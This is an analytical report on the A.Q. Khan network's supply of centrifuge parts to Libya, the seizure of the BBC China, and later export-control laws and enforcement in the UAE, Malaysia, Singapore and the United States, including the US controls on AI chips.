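On 4 October 2003, the *BBC China* was on its way from Dubai to Tripoli when it made an unscheduled stop at Taranto, in southern Italy. Bush later said that American and British intelligence had identified a shipment of parts from the Malaysian factory, followed it to Dubai and watched the network load it onto the ship. German and Italian authorities stopped the vessel after it passed through the Suez Canal. By one account, which Salisbury repeats in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), US and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload. US military trucks then took five of them to a guarded warehouse nearby.

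The manifest listed used machine parts. The shipment contained wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, holding nine types of aluminium part. The counts in the police inventory add up to 25,442 pieces, including 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps and crash rings. The matching numbers suggest parts for 2,208 identical machines, more than a fifth of what Libya had ordered, although any individual piece might have belonged to anything, as the licensing board said.

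The Mail & Guardian reported that some diplomats and analysts in Vienna believed Libya had told the CIA about the shipment, as a goodwill gesture during its talks with Washington and London. This cannot be ruled out, but the published evidence favours Bush's version. The United States and Britain had been watching the network for years, and by 2003 they had informants inside it. Swiss prosecutors date Urs Tinner's formal relationship with the CIA to that year. Some reports put it as early as 2000, but the Bikar papers make that less likely. In March 2002 he was still rejecting aluminium tubes because they were not good enough, which would be odd for an informant.

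Bush linked the seizure to the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of countries that had agreed earlier in 2003 to help one another intercept weapons cargo. Blackford notes that official US statements conflict on whether the initiative played any role. Either way, the essential steps were ordinary, because the German government could approach the ship's German owner and the ship had to pass close to a friendly port.

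The operation also missed a container of parts for the newer type of centrifuge, which stayed on the ship and reached Libya in March 2004, five months after the seizure. The Libyans, who had by then given up their weapons programmes, reported it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), a report to the agency's board that May. If the captain was working from a list of container numbers, one missing number would explain why the container stayed on board.

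Tahir told the Malaysian police that two more shipments had reached Libya. He said that the *BBC China* had also carried an aluminium casting and a dynamo from a Turkish supplier, for a workshop where Libya planned to make its own centrifuge parts, and that these were not confiscated. Two weeks after the seizure, he sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators from Turkey to Libya through Dubai. The police called this surprising and hinted that the action against the ship deserved some scepticism. Simple oversight seems likelier, though it is striking that Tahir could still use the same route so soon after the seizure.

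### What Libya ordered and what arrived

Libya's main order was for 10,000 L-2 centrifuges, the Libyan version of Pakistan's second model. According to Albright's book, the first deal was for 5,000, and the two sides later doubled it. Each machine had roughly 100 components, so the network had to find about a million parts. Milhollin and Motz wrote that a plant of this size could have made enough material for about ten bombs a year.

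The price is uncertain. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, recalled that his agency believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million. The Libyans replied that they had thought it was $200 million. SCOPE's contract came to less than four percent of either figure.

Most of the figures in this table come from the IAEA's May report. Those for the older L-1 type also draw on Dawn.

| Item | Ordered or agreed | Arrived by the end of 2003 |
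|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | About 220 | 20 complete machines and most of the parts for 200 more |
| L-2 centrifuges | 10,000 | Two test machines, and many parts that do not rotate |
| Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich | 20 tonnes | Three cylinders, holding about 1.65 tonnes |
| Supporting equipment for the L-2 plant | One complete set | None |

The first L-2 parts reached Libya in December 2002, the month of SCOPE's first consignment. IAEA inspectors examined the parts in January 2004 and found them still in unopened boxes, with no rotating parts among them. Rotors are the hardest components to make, and the L-2's had to be made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. In 2004 Albright's institute had still not established which workshop, if any, had agreed to make the rotors.

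Albright told Reuters that the late container was a shining example of the "failure of export controls", as Business Recorder reported. The missing rotors suggest that the controls were slightly more effective than that. The network had most success with parts that could pass for something else, and least with rotors, which needed special steel and special machines. Blackford argues more broadly that the controls must have worked at least partly, because otherwise Libya could have bought its equipment from established suppliers and would never have needed Khan. Both arguments are only slightly reassuring, because Libya had already obtained so much else, and Khan's associates might have solved the rotor problem with another year or two.

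### Would transshipment controls have stopped it?

After 2003, governments paid much more attention to transshipment. The Khan case seems to justify this, because the parts went through Dubai, which had almost no controls. But suppose the UAE had already had a strict transshipment law and customs officers willing to enforce it.

A law on goods in transit might not have applied. The Malaysian police speak of transshipment, but SCOPE's papers named a company in Dubai as the receiver and did not mention Libya. Strictly speaking, the parts were exported from Malaysia to the UAE and then re-exported to Libya. A transit law would cover them only if they had stayed in a free zone or another area outside customs control, so the network could have avoided it by clearing them through customs in the ordinary way. To be sure of catching them, the UAE would also have needed controls on re-exports.

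A customs officer could have spotted a problem without recognising the parts, which even nuclear specialists could not identify from photographs. The manifest listed used machine parts, but the containers held thousands of new, identical pieces in boxes from an engineering firm. That false description would have been reason enough to hold the shipment and ask questions. So an inspection could well have worked if someone had picked those containers. The only obvious reason to pick them was their destination, and in 2003 a port that depended on fast handling was not going to open everything bound for Libya.

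Even perfect inspections in Dubai would have covered only part of the operation. Khan told Tahir that uranium hexafluoride and centrifuges had been flown directly from Pakistan to Libya. Those cargoes did not need a hub because the senders could use Pakistan's own airports. The network could also have moved its business to another port. Tahir had already shifted his production plans from Turkey to Malaysia, and a few trading companies are much easier to move than a factory.

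Export controls in Malaysia would have applied earlier in the supply chain. If Malaysia had written the NSG's Trigger List into its law, it could have required a licence for centrifuge casings and molecular pumps regardless of destination, so naming a false buyer in Dubai would not have avoided the requirement. SCOPE would have had to describe the parts to an official unless Tinner prevented it. But the list covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for enrichment, and a company that believes it is making oilfield parts won't apply for a licence under that heading. The law would still have helped if an official had visited the factory with the list and asked to see the drawings.

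Transshipment controls alone would probably not have stopped the Libyan deal. They would have made it more likely that the network was caught by accident, for example through a random search or a curious clerk, and that might have mattered over four consignments. To catch shipments more reliably, officers in Dubai would have needed someone to tell them which containers to open.

### Could any one government have seen the whole chain?

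Each government could see a small and fairly innocent part of the network from its own territory. In Singapore, a metal dealer was selling aluminium to an engineering firm across the border. Manufacturers in Britain and France were selling common machine tools. Swiss officials could have noticed more, since several members of the Tinner family were buying machines and parts for customers abroad. The factory was in Malaysia, but the police found no document that connected SCOPE to Libya. Only Tahir and Tinner are said to have known about the onward shipments.

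Customs officials in Dubai were best placed to link the shipments, because parts from Malaysia, Turkey and Switzerland all arrived there and shipments to Libya left from there. If they had compared arrivals with departures, they might have noticed that several small trading firms were receiving precision metalwork and that somebody was sending it on to the same country. But the goods arrived in one company's name and could leave in another's, under a new description, and nobody in Dubai had the job of matching them. Officials there could not have seen everything anyway, because the direct flights from Pakistan did not pass through Dubai and the supporting equipment for the L-2 plant was still in another African country, which Libyan engineers had visited for training. The IAEA did not name that country, but it may have been South Africa, where Blackford reports that a clandestine factory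 was operating.

The network probably also had no head office to raid. Bush called Khan its director and Tahir his deputy. Tahir, who had reason to play down his role, told the police that it was a loose group without a head or a deputy. The pattern of supply partly supports his account. Many of the European middlemen had known Khan since the 1980s, long before Tahir was shipping anything, and some suppliers did not know what their goods were for.

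The United States and Britain knew more about the network than any other government. By Bush's account, their intelligence officers spent several years recording conversations, following members of the network and tracing its payments. They did not have to rely on export licences or customs declarations, which would have led them only as far as Aryash Trading. But they could not search a warehouse in Dubai or a factory in Shah Alam on their own authority. The CIA and MI6 did not take their information to Malaysia's Special Branch until 10 November 2003, five weeks after the seizure and about three months after the last consignment had left the country.

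There may have been good reasons to wait. A warning to Malaysia or the UAE could have reached Tahir, and seizing the parts on the way to Tripoli proved where they were going, which a seizure in Shah Alam could not have done. Salisbury adds that the physical evidence let Washington and London confront Libya without revealing all their sources. But the delay meant that the factory had already sent three consignments before the one in Taranto, and parts had been arriving in Libya for ten months.

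Inspectors got their fullest picture of the network only after Libya opened its stores and they could trace the crates back to their source, and even then they needed help from many governments. The August edition of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) confirmed that the network had arranged the production and delivery of parts for all 10,000 centrifuges. But the agency was still looking for a consignment of process equipment that had been sent to Libya and never arrived.

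## Prosecutions and new laws after 2004

After the seizure of the *BBC China*, each government dealt with the members of the Khan network it could reach under its existing laws. Men who had worked on the same Libyan order received very different treatment. *Rogues' gallery* (2006), a survey in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reviewed the legal status of the main suspects three years after the seizure. Of the men in the table below, only the Dutch businessman Henk Slebos had been sentenced by then.

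| Person | Country | Charge or legal basis | Outcome | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | None | Pardon in February 2004, then house arrest until 2009 | His standing as a national hero, and questions about the army's role |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | No charge; detention under the Internal Security Act | Detention from May 2004 to June 2008 | No suitable export offence |
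| Urs and Marco Tinner | Switzerland | War materials law | 50 and 41 months in 2012, already served | Links to the CIA; destruction of evidence |
| Friedrich Tinner, their father | Switzerland | War materials law | 24 months in 2012, suspended | Links to the CIA; destruction of evidence |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Weapons and foreign trade laws | Five and a half years in 2008, less time in custody | Collapse of the first trial over withheld evidence |
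| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Nuclear and non-proliferation laws | 18 years in 2007, all suspended, with three years of house arrest | Plea bargain |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Nuclear and non-proliferation laws | 13 years in 2008, all suspended | Plea bargain; serious illness |
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands | Export law | One year in 2005, eight months of it suspended | Charges covered only a few shipments, to Pakistan |
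| Peter Griffin | Britain | None | No charge | Business mostly outside Britain |

The sentences alone are a poor guide to how strict each country was. Malaysia detained Tahir for four years without ever charging him. Switzerland held Urs Tinner for about as long before prosecutors filed charges, and a court later sentenced him and his brother to the time they had already served.

The German and South African cases are the easiest to compare because they concerned the same part of the Libyan order, the pipework and other equipment that would have fed uranium gas through the centrifuges. According to *Rogues' gallery*, investigators alleged that Lerch, a German engineer, had tried to get pipes for the Libyan plant from South Africa. In September 2004, South African police found the equipment in eleven shipping containers at a factory south of Johannesburg. A German court sentenced Lerch to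 five and a half years in prison. Wisser, who had arranged the work in South Africa, and his colleague Geiges both pleaded guilty and avoided prison. The factory's owner became a state witness, and prosecutors dropped the charges against him. South Africa had suitable laws and the equipment as evidence, yet none of these three men served a prison sentence. Their cooperation may have been more useful to investigators abroad than jailing them for a few years.

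### What got in the way

The Malaysian police had found no offence under Malaysian law that covered Tahir's work, so the government held him under a security law that allowed detention without trial for two years at a time. Detention kept him out of business, but it produced no public evidence and no court judgment to warn other traders.

Germany and Switzerland had suitable criminal laws but struggled with secret evidence. Lerch's first trial, in Mannheim, collapsed in 2006 after the judges learned that prosecutors had not given the court all the relevant documents. In Switzerland, the Tinners were much harder to prosecute because they had helped the CIA, which contributed to exposing the network. The Swiss government ordered officials to destroy the Tinner files in November 2007, saying they included designs for nuclear weapons, and refused to let prosecutors pursue the family for illegally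 working with a foreign intelligence service. A parliamentary committee later criticised the government for destroying far more than the dangerous designs.

Pakistan protected Khan for political reasons. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the day after he confessed on television, and the government never let foreign investigators question him directly. A court ended his house arrest in 2009, and he died in 2021 without facing trial.

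Britain never charged Griffin, a British engineer. The Malaysian police had linked him to Gulf Technical Industries, the named buyer of the Malaysian parts, but he denied any wrongdoing. Until 2004, British law did not cover most deals that Britons arranged between two foreign countries, so a prosecution would have been difficult in any case.

Slebos's case is the best evidence that a conviction did not necessarily stop someone from working for the network. A chronology attached to the Wisconsin Project's *Comments on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2007) records that in 1983 he reportedly tried to export an oscilloscope without a licence to a firm in the UAE, with Pakistan the suspected destination. He reportedly went to jail for a year in 1985. He went on buying for Khan, and according to *Rogues' gallery* his work for the network lasted more than two decades. In 2005 a Dutch court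 gave him another one-year sentence, most of it suspended.

### Closing companies in Dubai

The UAE had no export control law in 2004, but Dawn reported that by early April the country had shut SMB, Tahir's computer firm, and frozen its accounts. The central bank's governor said a committee would investigate. Earlier that year, the bank had said it would look into Tahir's business only if proof of wrongdoing emerged. No trial in the UAE is publicly known to have followed.

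*Iranian Entities' Illicit Military Procurement Networks* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) describes a US indictment of 16 foreign people and companies accused of supplying Iran. None had yet been tried. Prosecutors alleged that Mayrow General Trading and its affiliates in Dubai bought American electronics under false end-user declarations and sent them to Iran. Four Dubai companies that placed most of the orders shared an address and the same two managers. The goods included microcontrollers and GPS equipment of types found in homemade bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

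The United States reportedly learned of Mayrow's activities in March 2005 and asked the UAE to stop them. The UAE resisted for two years, then closed the company in March 2007.

A few days before that month began, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published a proposal that could have made almost any American sale to Dubai more difficult. In *Country Group C* (2007), the agency said it was considering a new category of countries, "Destinations of Diversion Concern". BIS would choose them partly by the volume of goods passing through them and the weakness of their export controls. It would also consider whether a government had shown it could not control diversion, and whether it was unwilling or unable to help the United States intercept shipments. One criterion was that the government was not directly involved in the diversion, so the category was for governments that had failed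 to stop it.

Exporters to these countries might need licences for more goods, and could lose exceptions that let them ship without a licence. Applications could take longer because of extra checks on buyers, and BIS might refuse more of them or attach more conditions. These changes would have affected honest traders as well as smugglers, so they were a more serious threat to a port that depended on re-exports than the closure of one company.

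BIS did not name any country. The Wisconsin Project recommended listing the UAE among the first. It also wanted BIS to consider how much each hub traded with countries such as Iran. It wrote that a listing "may prompt" the UAE to introduce export and transit controls.

### Did the threat produce the UAE's law?

At the end of August 2007, six months after BIS proposed Country Group C, the UAE issued Federal Law No. 13. The law required licences to export or re-export listed strategic goods, including dual-use ones, and let the government restrict trade for security or foreign policy reasons. BIS never put Country Group C into effect.

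Many people have concluded that the threat worked. In *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024) write that BIS did not need to complete the rule because the countries it targeted created control systems. They recommend using the same threat against hubs that let sensitive goods reach Russia. But their only cited source for this success is the BIS notice, which predates the UAE's law and so cannot show why the UAE passed it.

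The timing suggests that the notice prompted the law, especially because the UAE closed Mayrow within weeks of the notice after two years of refusing. But six months is a short time to conceive, draft and pass a new system of export controls. Resolution 1540 had required the UAE to create one since 2004, and the Khan affair had embarrassed it. The UAE was also becoming interested in nuclear power, and the nuclear cooperation agreement it signed with the United States in 2009 would have been much harder to obtain without an export control law.

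Malaysia's example also weakens the argument that the threat of listing led countries to pass new laws. Malaysia was an obvious candidate for the list after the Khan affair, yet it passed its law three years after the UAE, long after the proposal had stalled. The most likely explanation is that the UAE was already moving towards a law and the threat made it move faster. The threat could do little for enforcement, which takes staff and money every year. The UAE did not set up the committee responsible for running its controls until 2009.

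### The laws in Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, days before Prime Minister Najib Razak travelled to Washington for President Barack Obama's nuclear security summit. The timing was almost certainly deliberate. Najib wanted better relations with the United States, which had pressed Malaysia for such a law since the Khan affair. Malaysia also had a commercial interest, because its electronics industry depended on foreign companies being able to send it sensitive equipment.

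The Act covers exports, transshipment, transit and brokering, which means arranging a sale between other parties. It includes a catch-all control for unlisted goods, and offenders can face long prison terms and fines of millions of ringgit. Had it been in force at the time of the Libyan order, Tahir would have needed official approval to arrange deals in listed goods from Malaysia, and the authorities could have charged him even if the goods had never entered the country. The police would have had an offence to investigate, although SCOPE could still have pleaded ignorance.

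The Act has also been easy to extend to new goods. In 2025, Malaysia used it to require permits for shipments of American AI chips.

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act had already come into force in January 2003, nine months before the *BBC China* seizure. It covers exports, transshipment, transit and brokering. Singapore was then completing a free-trade agreement with the United States, which may have encouraged it to pass the law. The law was not yet in force when Bikar Metal Asia invoiced controlled aluminium tubes in June 2002.

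Local export control laws do not enforce every American restriction. The United States bans most exports to Iran, including many everyday goods. Singapore and Malaysia control listed goods and goods suspected of being meant for weapons, and they apply UN sanctions, but have no general duty to enforce a US embargo. Prosecutors alleged that in May 2007 a Malaysian company named a Singapore firm as the end user of 211 radio control devices and accessories from Chicago, and that the firm then sent them to Iran on the Iranian national airline. Singapore's Act had been in force for more than four years, but if the devices were not on its list, a customs officer may have had no reason to stop them.

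### Moving from Dubai to Malaysia

The Mayrow indictment lists 18 successful or attempted purchases through Dubai between 2004 and 2006, and 13 through Malaysia between late 2006 and early 2008. Albright and colleagues write that the Malaysian branch, run by the company Vast Solution, appears to have gradually replaced the Dubai branch after the UAE closed Mayrow.

The move seems to have begun earlier. The last order in the Dubai list is from 4 November 2006, and the first in the Malaysian list is from 26 November, about three months before the proposal for Country Group C. Mayrow placed several of the early Malaysian orders. The United States had already sanctioned the main companies and people in 2006, so they had good reason to put another company's name on their paperwork. The closure probably completed a move that the US sanctions had started.

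This makes it harder to solve the problem one hub at a time. Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law until 2010, and the network could move there easily because it needed only a buyer with a new name and a plausible end user. In one email, an Iranian executive told Vast Solution to name a university department, then added, "of course you can use any other company as end-user". However, an indictment includes only what investigators found, and the American goods listed in this one are weak evidence about orders placed in Europe or Asia.

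### How the hubs score

The Peddling Peril Index compares countries more broadly. Its latest edition was published in June 2024 and is based mainly on information from 2022 and 2023. The research team gave points for 104 indicators, such as whether a country has a law on transit, and deducted points for some failings. It also adjusted the scores twice based on expert judgement. Enforcement and the ability to stop proliferation financing, meaning payments for weapons-related trade, count twice as much as legislation.

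| Category | Maximum | Singapore | UAE | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International commitment | 100 | 70 | 59 | 43 |
| Legislation | 200 | 192 | 200 | 198 |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 200 | 166 | 166 | 145 |
| Ability to prevent proliferation financing | 400 | 265 | 163 | 190 |
| Adequacy of enforcement | 400 | 348 | 312 | 305 |
| Published total | 1,300 | 1,041 | 898 | 881 |
| World rank | | 5th | 36th | 40th |

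The UAE's category scores add up to two points more than its published total, but this hardly affects the comparison. The UAE had no export control law when Khan's associates were using its ports, and it now has full marks for legislation. None of the 56 countries in the index's group of potential suppliers, including the United States and Germany, got a perfect score. Among the 58 countries that the team classed as transshipment concerns, Singapore had the highest score, the UAE the fourth highest and Malaysia the fifth.

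The enforcement scores are harder to believe. The UAE and Malaysia both scored higher than Switzerland (288) and Norway (296). Perhaps the UAE and Malaysia do enforce their laws better, but the team could not observe most of what matters for judging enforcement. It relied on public information and interviews, sent no staff on inspection visits and had no access to governments' private data on investigations or supply chains.

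Albright and colleagues warn that a high score does not mean a system is adequate or free of serious gaps. The index is most useful for finding countries that lack basic laws. Only 76 of the 200 countries and territories it covers had comprehensive legislation on exports of nuclear and dual-use goods. Once a country has passed the laws, joined the agreements and set up an agency, the index is a poor guide to how diligently that agency works.

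The new laws have changed some official practice. When a German company applies to export nuclear-related goods to the UAE, the German licensing agency can send the buyer's end-user declaration to its Emirati counterpart for review. The UAE had no such office in 2003. The review can expose a false buyer before the goods leave Germany, which is much better than searching for them in a free zone. But it works only if the exporter applies for a licence and officials in the UAE know enough about the buyer to recognise a front company.

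### New companies for Pakistan

A later Pakistani network still used a supplier in the UAE, Pegasus General Trading, while the 2007 law was in force. The Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* traced the network through company registers, shipping data and website records. Pegasus's customers included Khan Research Laboratories, the enrichment centre named after A.Q. Khan. In March 2020 BIS put Pegasus on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. BIS said Pegasus had tried to buy goods for Pakistan's nuclear programme and had given false information during an end-use check.

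The network soon found a replacement. Odyssey General Trading received its Emirati business licence in May 2020, two months after the listing, and one of its shareholders was Pegasus's registered manager. From April 2021, Odyssey made more than 80 shipments to Genesis, a Pakistani company with close links to Pegasus's former main customer. BIS listed Odyssey in February 2022. In March, a third company, Taantu General Trading, was set up in the UAE. Taantu shipped to Genesis more than 40 times between July and December, while Odyssey shipped three times. In June 2023, neither Taantu nor Genesis was on the Entity List.

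BIS took nearly two years to list Odyssey, but the network replaced it in about a month. The listings still forced the network to register new companies and sharply reduced its trade with each listed supplier. The Wisconsin Project recommends targeting the people behind the companies, who are harder to replace. That seems right, since the same names and addresses kept reappearing. The UAE was in the best position to do this, because its own authorities licensed the companies and had better records than the public ones researchers in Washington used to find the connections.

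The shipping data does not prove that the UAE ignored its own law, because it does not show who finally used the goods or whether each item was on the Emirati control list. A US listing also does not make it a crime in the UAE to sell to the listed company. Even so, the Wisconsin Project describes no Emirati action against any of these companies, and its account is hard to reconcile with an enforcement score of 312 out of 400.

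Other buyers for Pakistan did not need the three hubs. In an order published in the Federal Register (2020), BIS accused five men of using companies in Pakistan, Hong Kong, Canada and Britain to buy American goods for Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission and a missile organisation. All five faced criminal charges in New Hampshire and were still at large. Some of the goods went straight from the United States to Pakistan. In one case, BIS said, a buyer claimed that the items were for MRI rooms in hospitals. In another, the manufacturer sold electronics to a company in West Virginia, and the goods then went through Hong Kong. The index ranks Britain third in the world and Canada 21st, so strong national systems did not protect against false customers.

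### Iran and the UAE since 2007

Trade between Dubai and Iran continued on a large scale after the UAE passed its 2007 law. The United States has sanctioned 353 companies and other entities linked to the UAE for financial activity involving Iran, nearly a quarter of all its Iran-related listings, according to The Washington Institute's *Shutting Iran’s Emirati Back Door to Banks and Supply Chains*. Only China had more, with 469. In the year to August 2026, the Treasury listed at least 154 UAE-based entities. These figures partly reflect how hard Washington was looking, and many of the cases concern banking rather than goods, but they do not suggest that the law made it difficult for Iranian buyers to work in Dubai.

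War began between Iran, the United States and Israel in February 2026. In August, after weeks of Iranian attacks on its oil shipping interests, the UAE suspended all trade with Iran, including financial transactions, according to The Maritime Executive's *UAE Suspends Trade With Iran Following Antiship Missile Strike*. The Washington Institute's analysts thought the UAE was ready to do what no earlier sanctions or diplomacy had achieved. The UAE had been legally able to restrict trade for security reasons for 19 years, and the attacks gave it a reason to do so, though the experts quoted in Al-Monitor's *UAE-Iran trade relationship becomes key test of Trump’s wartime strategy* (2026) saw risks for both countries.

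It is too early to tell how well the UAE is enforcing the suspension. In November, a Reuters investigation, published by Arab News as *Iran’s hidden web of military agencies* (2026), described a network of more than 5,000 entities that was still importing parts for missiles and drones. According to Alhurra's *The UAE Struggles to Shut Down Iran’s Financial Network* (2026), the US Treasury announced measures on 2 December against the UAE branches of a Pakistani bank, which it accused of handling hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions. Some of those transactions may date from before August, because sanctions often come months after the conduct they punish.

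## US law abroad: making rules and enforcing them

A trader in Dubai can break American export law without breaking any law of the UAE. International lawyers explain this by distinguishing two powers. *Jurisdiction to prescribe* is the power a state claims to make rules for conduct at home and abroad. *Jurisdiction to enforce* is the power to inspect, seize and arrest, which a state normally has only on its own territory. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom allows it. The court left states much freer to make laws about conduct abroad.

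The United States claims wide power to make rules about chips but has little power to enforce them abroad. It can forbid a Malaysian company from selling a server to the company next door. If the company sells it anyway, American agents in Kuala Lumpur may not force their way into the warehouse, seize the server or arrest the manager. They have to ask the Malaysian police, who enforce Malaysian law.

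Other governments have sometimes contested the American rules themselves. In June 1982, the Reagan administration extended a ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms that built turbines from American designs. The British and French governments ordered companies to fulfil their contracts anyway, and the companies obeyed these governments, which could send officials to their factories. Washington cut several of the companies off from American goods, but the dispute was damaging the alliance, and Reagan lifted the ban in November.

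### How a chip stays under US law

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's accelerators in Taiwan, and other companies mount them in servers in Asia or Mexico. Many of these chips reach their buyers without entering the United States.

US-origin goods stay under the Export Administration Regulations, BIS's rulebook, no matter how many times they are resold. For chips made abroad, BIS relies on the *foreign direct product rule*. Broadly, it covers a foreign-made chip if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it was made in a factory whose major equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines and design software, so nearly every AI accelerator meets the test.

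The foreign direct product rule for AI chips at first applied mainly to chips bound for China. It now applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster considers BIS's decision in November 2026 to keep that scope a major development. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Thailand can therefore be subject to US rules even though US customs officers have no chance to inspect it and nobody files a US export declaration. As a result, the rule gives BIS authority over shipments about which it has very little information.

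US rules also cover later sales, including some that are not re-exports. An *in-country transfer* is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, such as when a data-centre firm in Johor sells ten servers to another local company. The servers do not cross a border, so Malaysian customs has no reason to inspect them, but the seller may still need US government permission.

A Chinese company could get around rules based only on destination by ordering chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia. To prevent this, BIS looks at where the buyer has its headquarters, regardless of where the servers are. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), sellers have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Group D:5 consists of countries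 under a US arms embargo, including China.

The headquarters test depends on the seller knowing who owns the buyer, and for a while it was unclear whether the test applied at all. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, moved the test to another part of the regulations. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and a company could easily have concluded that the headquarters test no longer applied either.

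BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the test had been in force all along. Quartz (2026) reported that the question by then was whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in places like Malaysia to buy unlicensed processors, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), BIS also told data centres that might have received unlicensed chips that they could keep using them for the time being. A stricter notice would have been hard to enforce, since BIS can't remove servers from a building in Johor, but this was a lenient response to a possible breach of a rule that BIS said was already in force.

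### What the United States can do abroad

American officials have several ways to act against diversion in other countries, but all depend on someone else's cooperation, or at least their fear of losing something.

| Tool | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| End-use check | A US officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and what they are doing | Consent of the host government |
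| Entity List | Sellers need a licence to supply the listed party with goods under US rules | Sellers who check the list and obey it |
| Denial order | A person or company may not take part in trade in goods under US rules | Trading partners who refuse to deal with that party |
| Extradition | Local police arrest a suspect, and local authorities hand the person over for trial in the United States | A legal basis, usually a treaty, and normally an offence in both countries |
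| Threat to supply | The US government makes goods harder to buy for a company or a whole country, or warns that it may | The buyers' need for those goods |

BIS cannot insist on an end-use check, but it can penalize a company whose government prevents one. Under a policy from October 2022, if the government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which brings extra paperwork and suspicion. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List. BIS presumably hopes the company will complain to its government.

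The Entity List works through suppliers, who risk prosecution if they ignore it. A listing can badly damage a large manufacturer with a well-known name and a factory it cannot move. It does much less to a small trading company, as the UAE firms showed by replacing one another as suppliers to Pakistan. BIS has also used the list rather sparingly recently. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes the changes in 2025 and the first half of 2026 as comparatively limited, with one significant exception, although two sets of revisions added 82 entities.

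A denial order covers more than a listing does, because it bars a party from buying, selling or handling any goods subject to US export rules, including everyday ones, and forbids others to help. BIS can issue a temporary order quickly, without first hearing from the other party, which is useful when a shipment is about to leave. Like a listing, the order doesn't directly stop a dealer who already has the chips from selling them to a customer who doesn't care about US rules.

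Extradition is the only tool in the table that can bring a person abroad to an American court against their will. The United States has extradition treaties with Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, but none with Indonesia, the UAE or China. Even with a treaty, courts normally ask whether the conduct would also be a crime locally. A broker in Singapore who only ignored an American licence requirement may have committed no offence there, but one who lied to a supplier about the end user may have committed fraud in both countries. American prosecutors therefore have a better chance if they can base the request on the lie. Some suspects fly to the United States, where agents can arrest them at the airport without extradition.

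BIS cannot search a building, seize a server or make an arrest abroad without the host government's permission. In the United States, it is a law enforcement agency whose special agents investigate and make arrests. David Peters, its assistant secretary for export enforcement, described its task to Congress as both civil and criminal enforcement (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*).

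### Staff and money

Even the work BIS is permitted to do abroad requires staff, and the agency has few. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, gave Congress figures for its enforcement arm in July (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). The agency-wide totals come from a trade lawyer's analysis (Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The US fiscal year 2026 ended in September.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for fiscal year 2027 |
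|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials posted abroad | 25 | 65 |

Torres puts the enforcement request at about $255 million. The two figures may count shared costs differently. The Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, confirms the overall increase of $215 million and says it would pay for hundreds of new special agents. Congress will decide the final amounts.

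The reported order for 2,400 H100s that CNAS described cost $120 million, almost as much as BIS spent in a year on enforcing all dual-use controls. Besides chips, that work covers aircraft parts, exports to Russia and Iran, and much else.

BIS has quickly expanded its small presence abroad. It had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, when Kessler wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If the 25 officials in his later testimony hold the same kind of post, the number has doubled in about a year. Before the increase, BIS had officers in nine places abroad, and a single officer covered Australia and all of Southeast Asia, including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*. Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control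 Officers at BIS* (2025) reported that a bill introduced in the House in July 2025 said dozens of countries had no assigned officer.

The shortage exists even though BIS has grown. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But 60 percent of the extra money came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS used it mainly to enforce controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and to set up an office for the security of information technology supply chains. The GAO also criticised BIS for having no long-term workforce plan. The chip controls added a large new task when the additional staff already had other work.

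More officers in Southeast Asia could make inspections more frequent and less predictable, so warehouses would be harder to prepare for them, but the officers would still need consent. Most of the new positions would be in the United States. That may be the better use of the money, because several of the alleged chip schemes involve buyers or shippers in places like Tampa and Los Angeles, where American agents can get a warrant.

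### From the first chip rules to the rule nobody enforced

The first broad controls on AI chips, in October 2022, required licences for exports to China. They set limits on a chip's computing performance and on the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that BIS relied too heavily on the second limit. A manufacturer could understate the connection speed or sell chips whose speed customers could change afterwards. Chinese developers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, although less efficiently.

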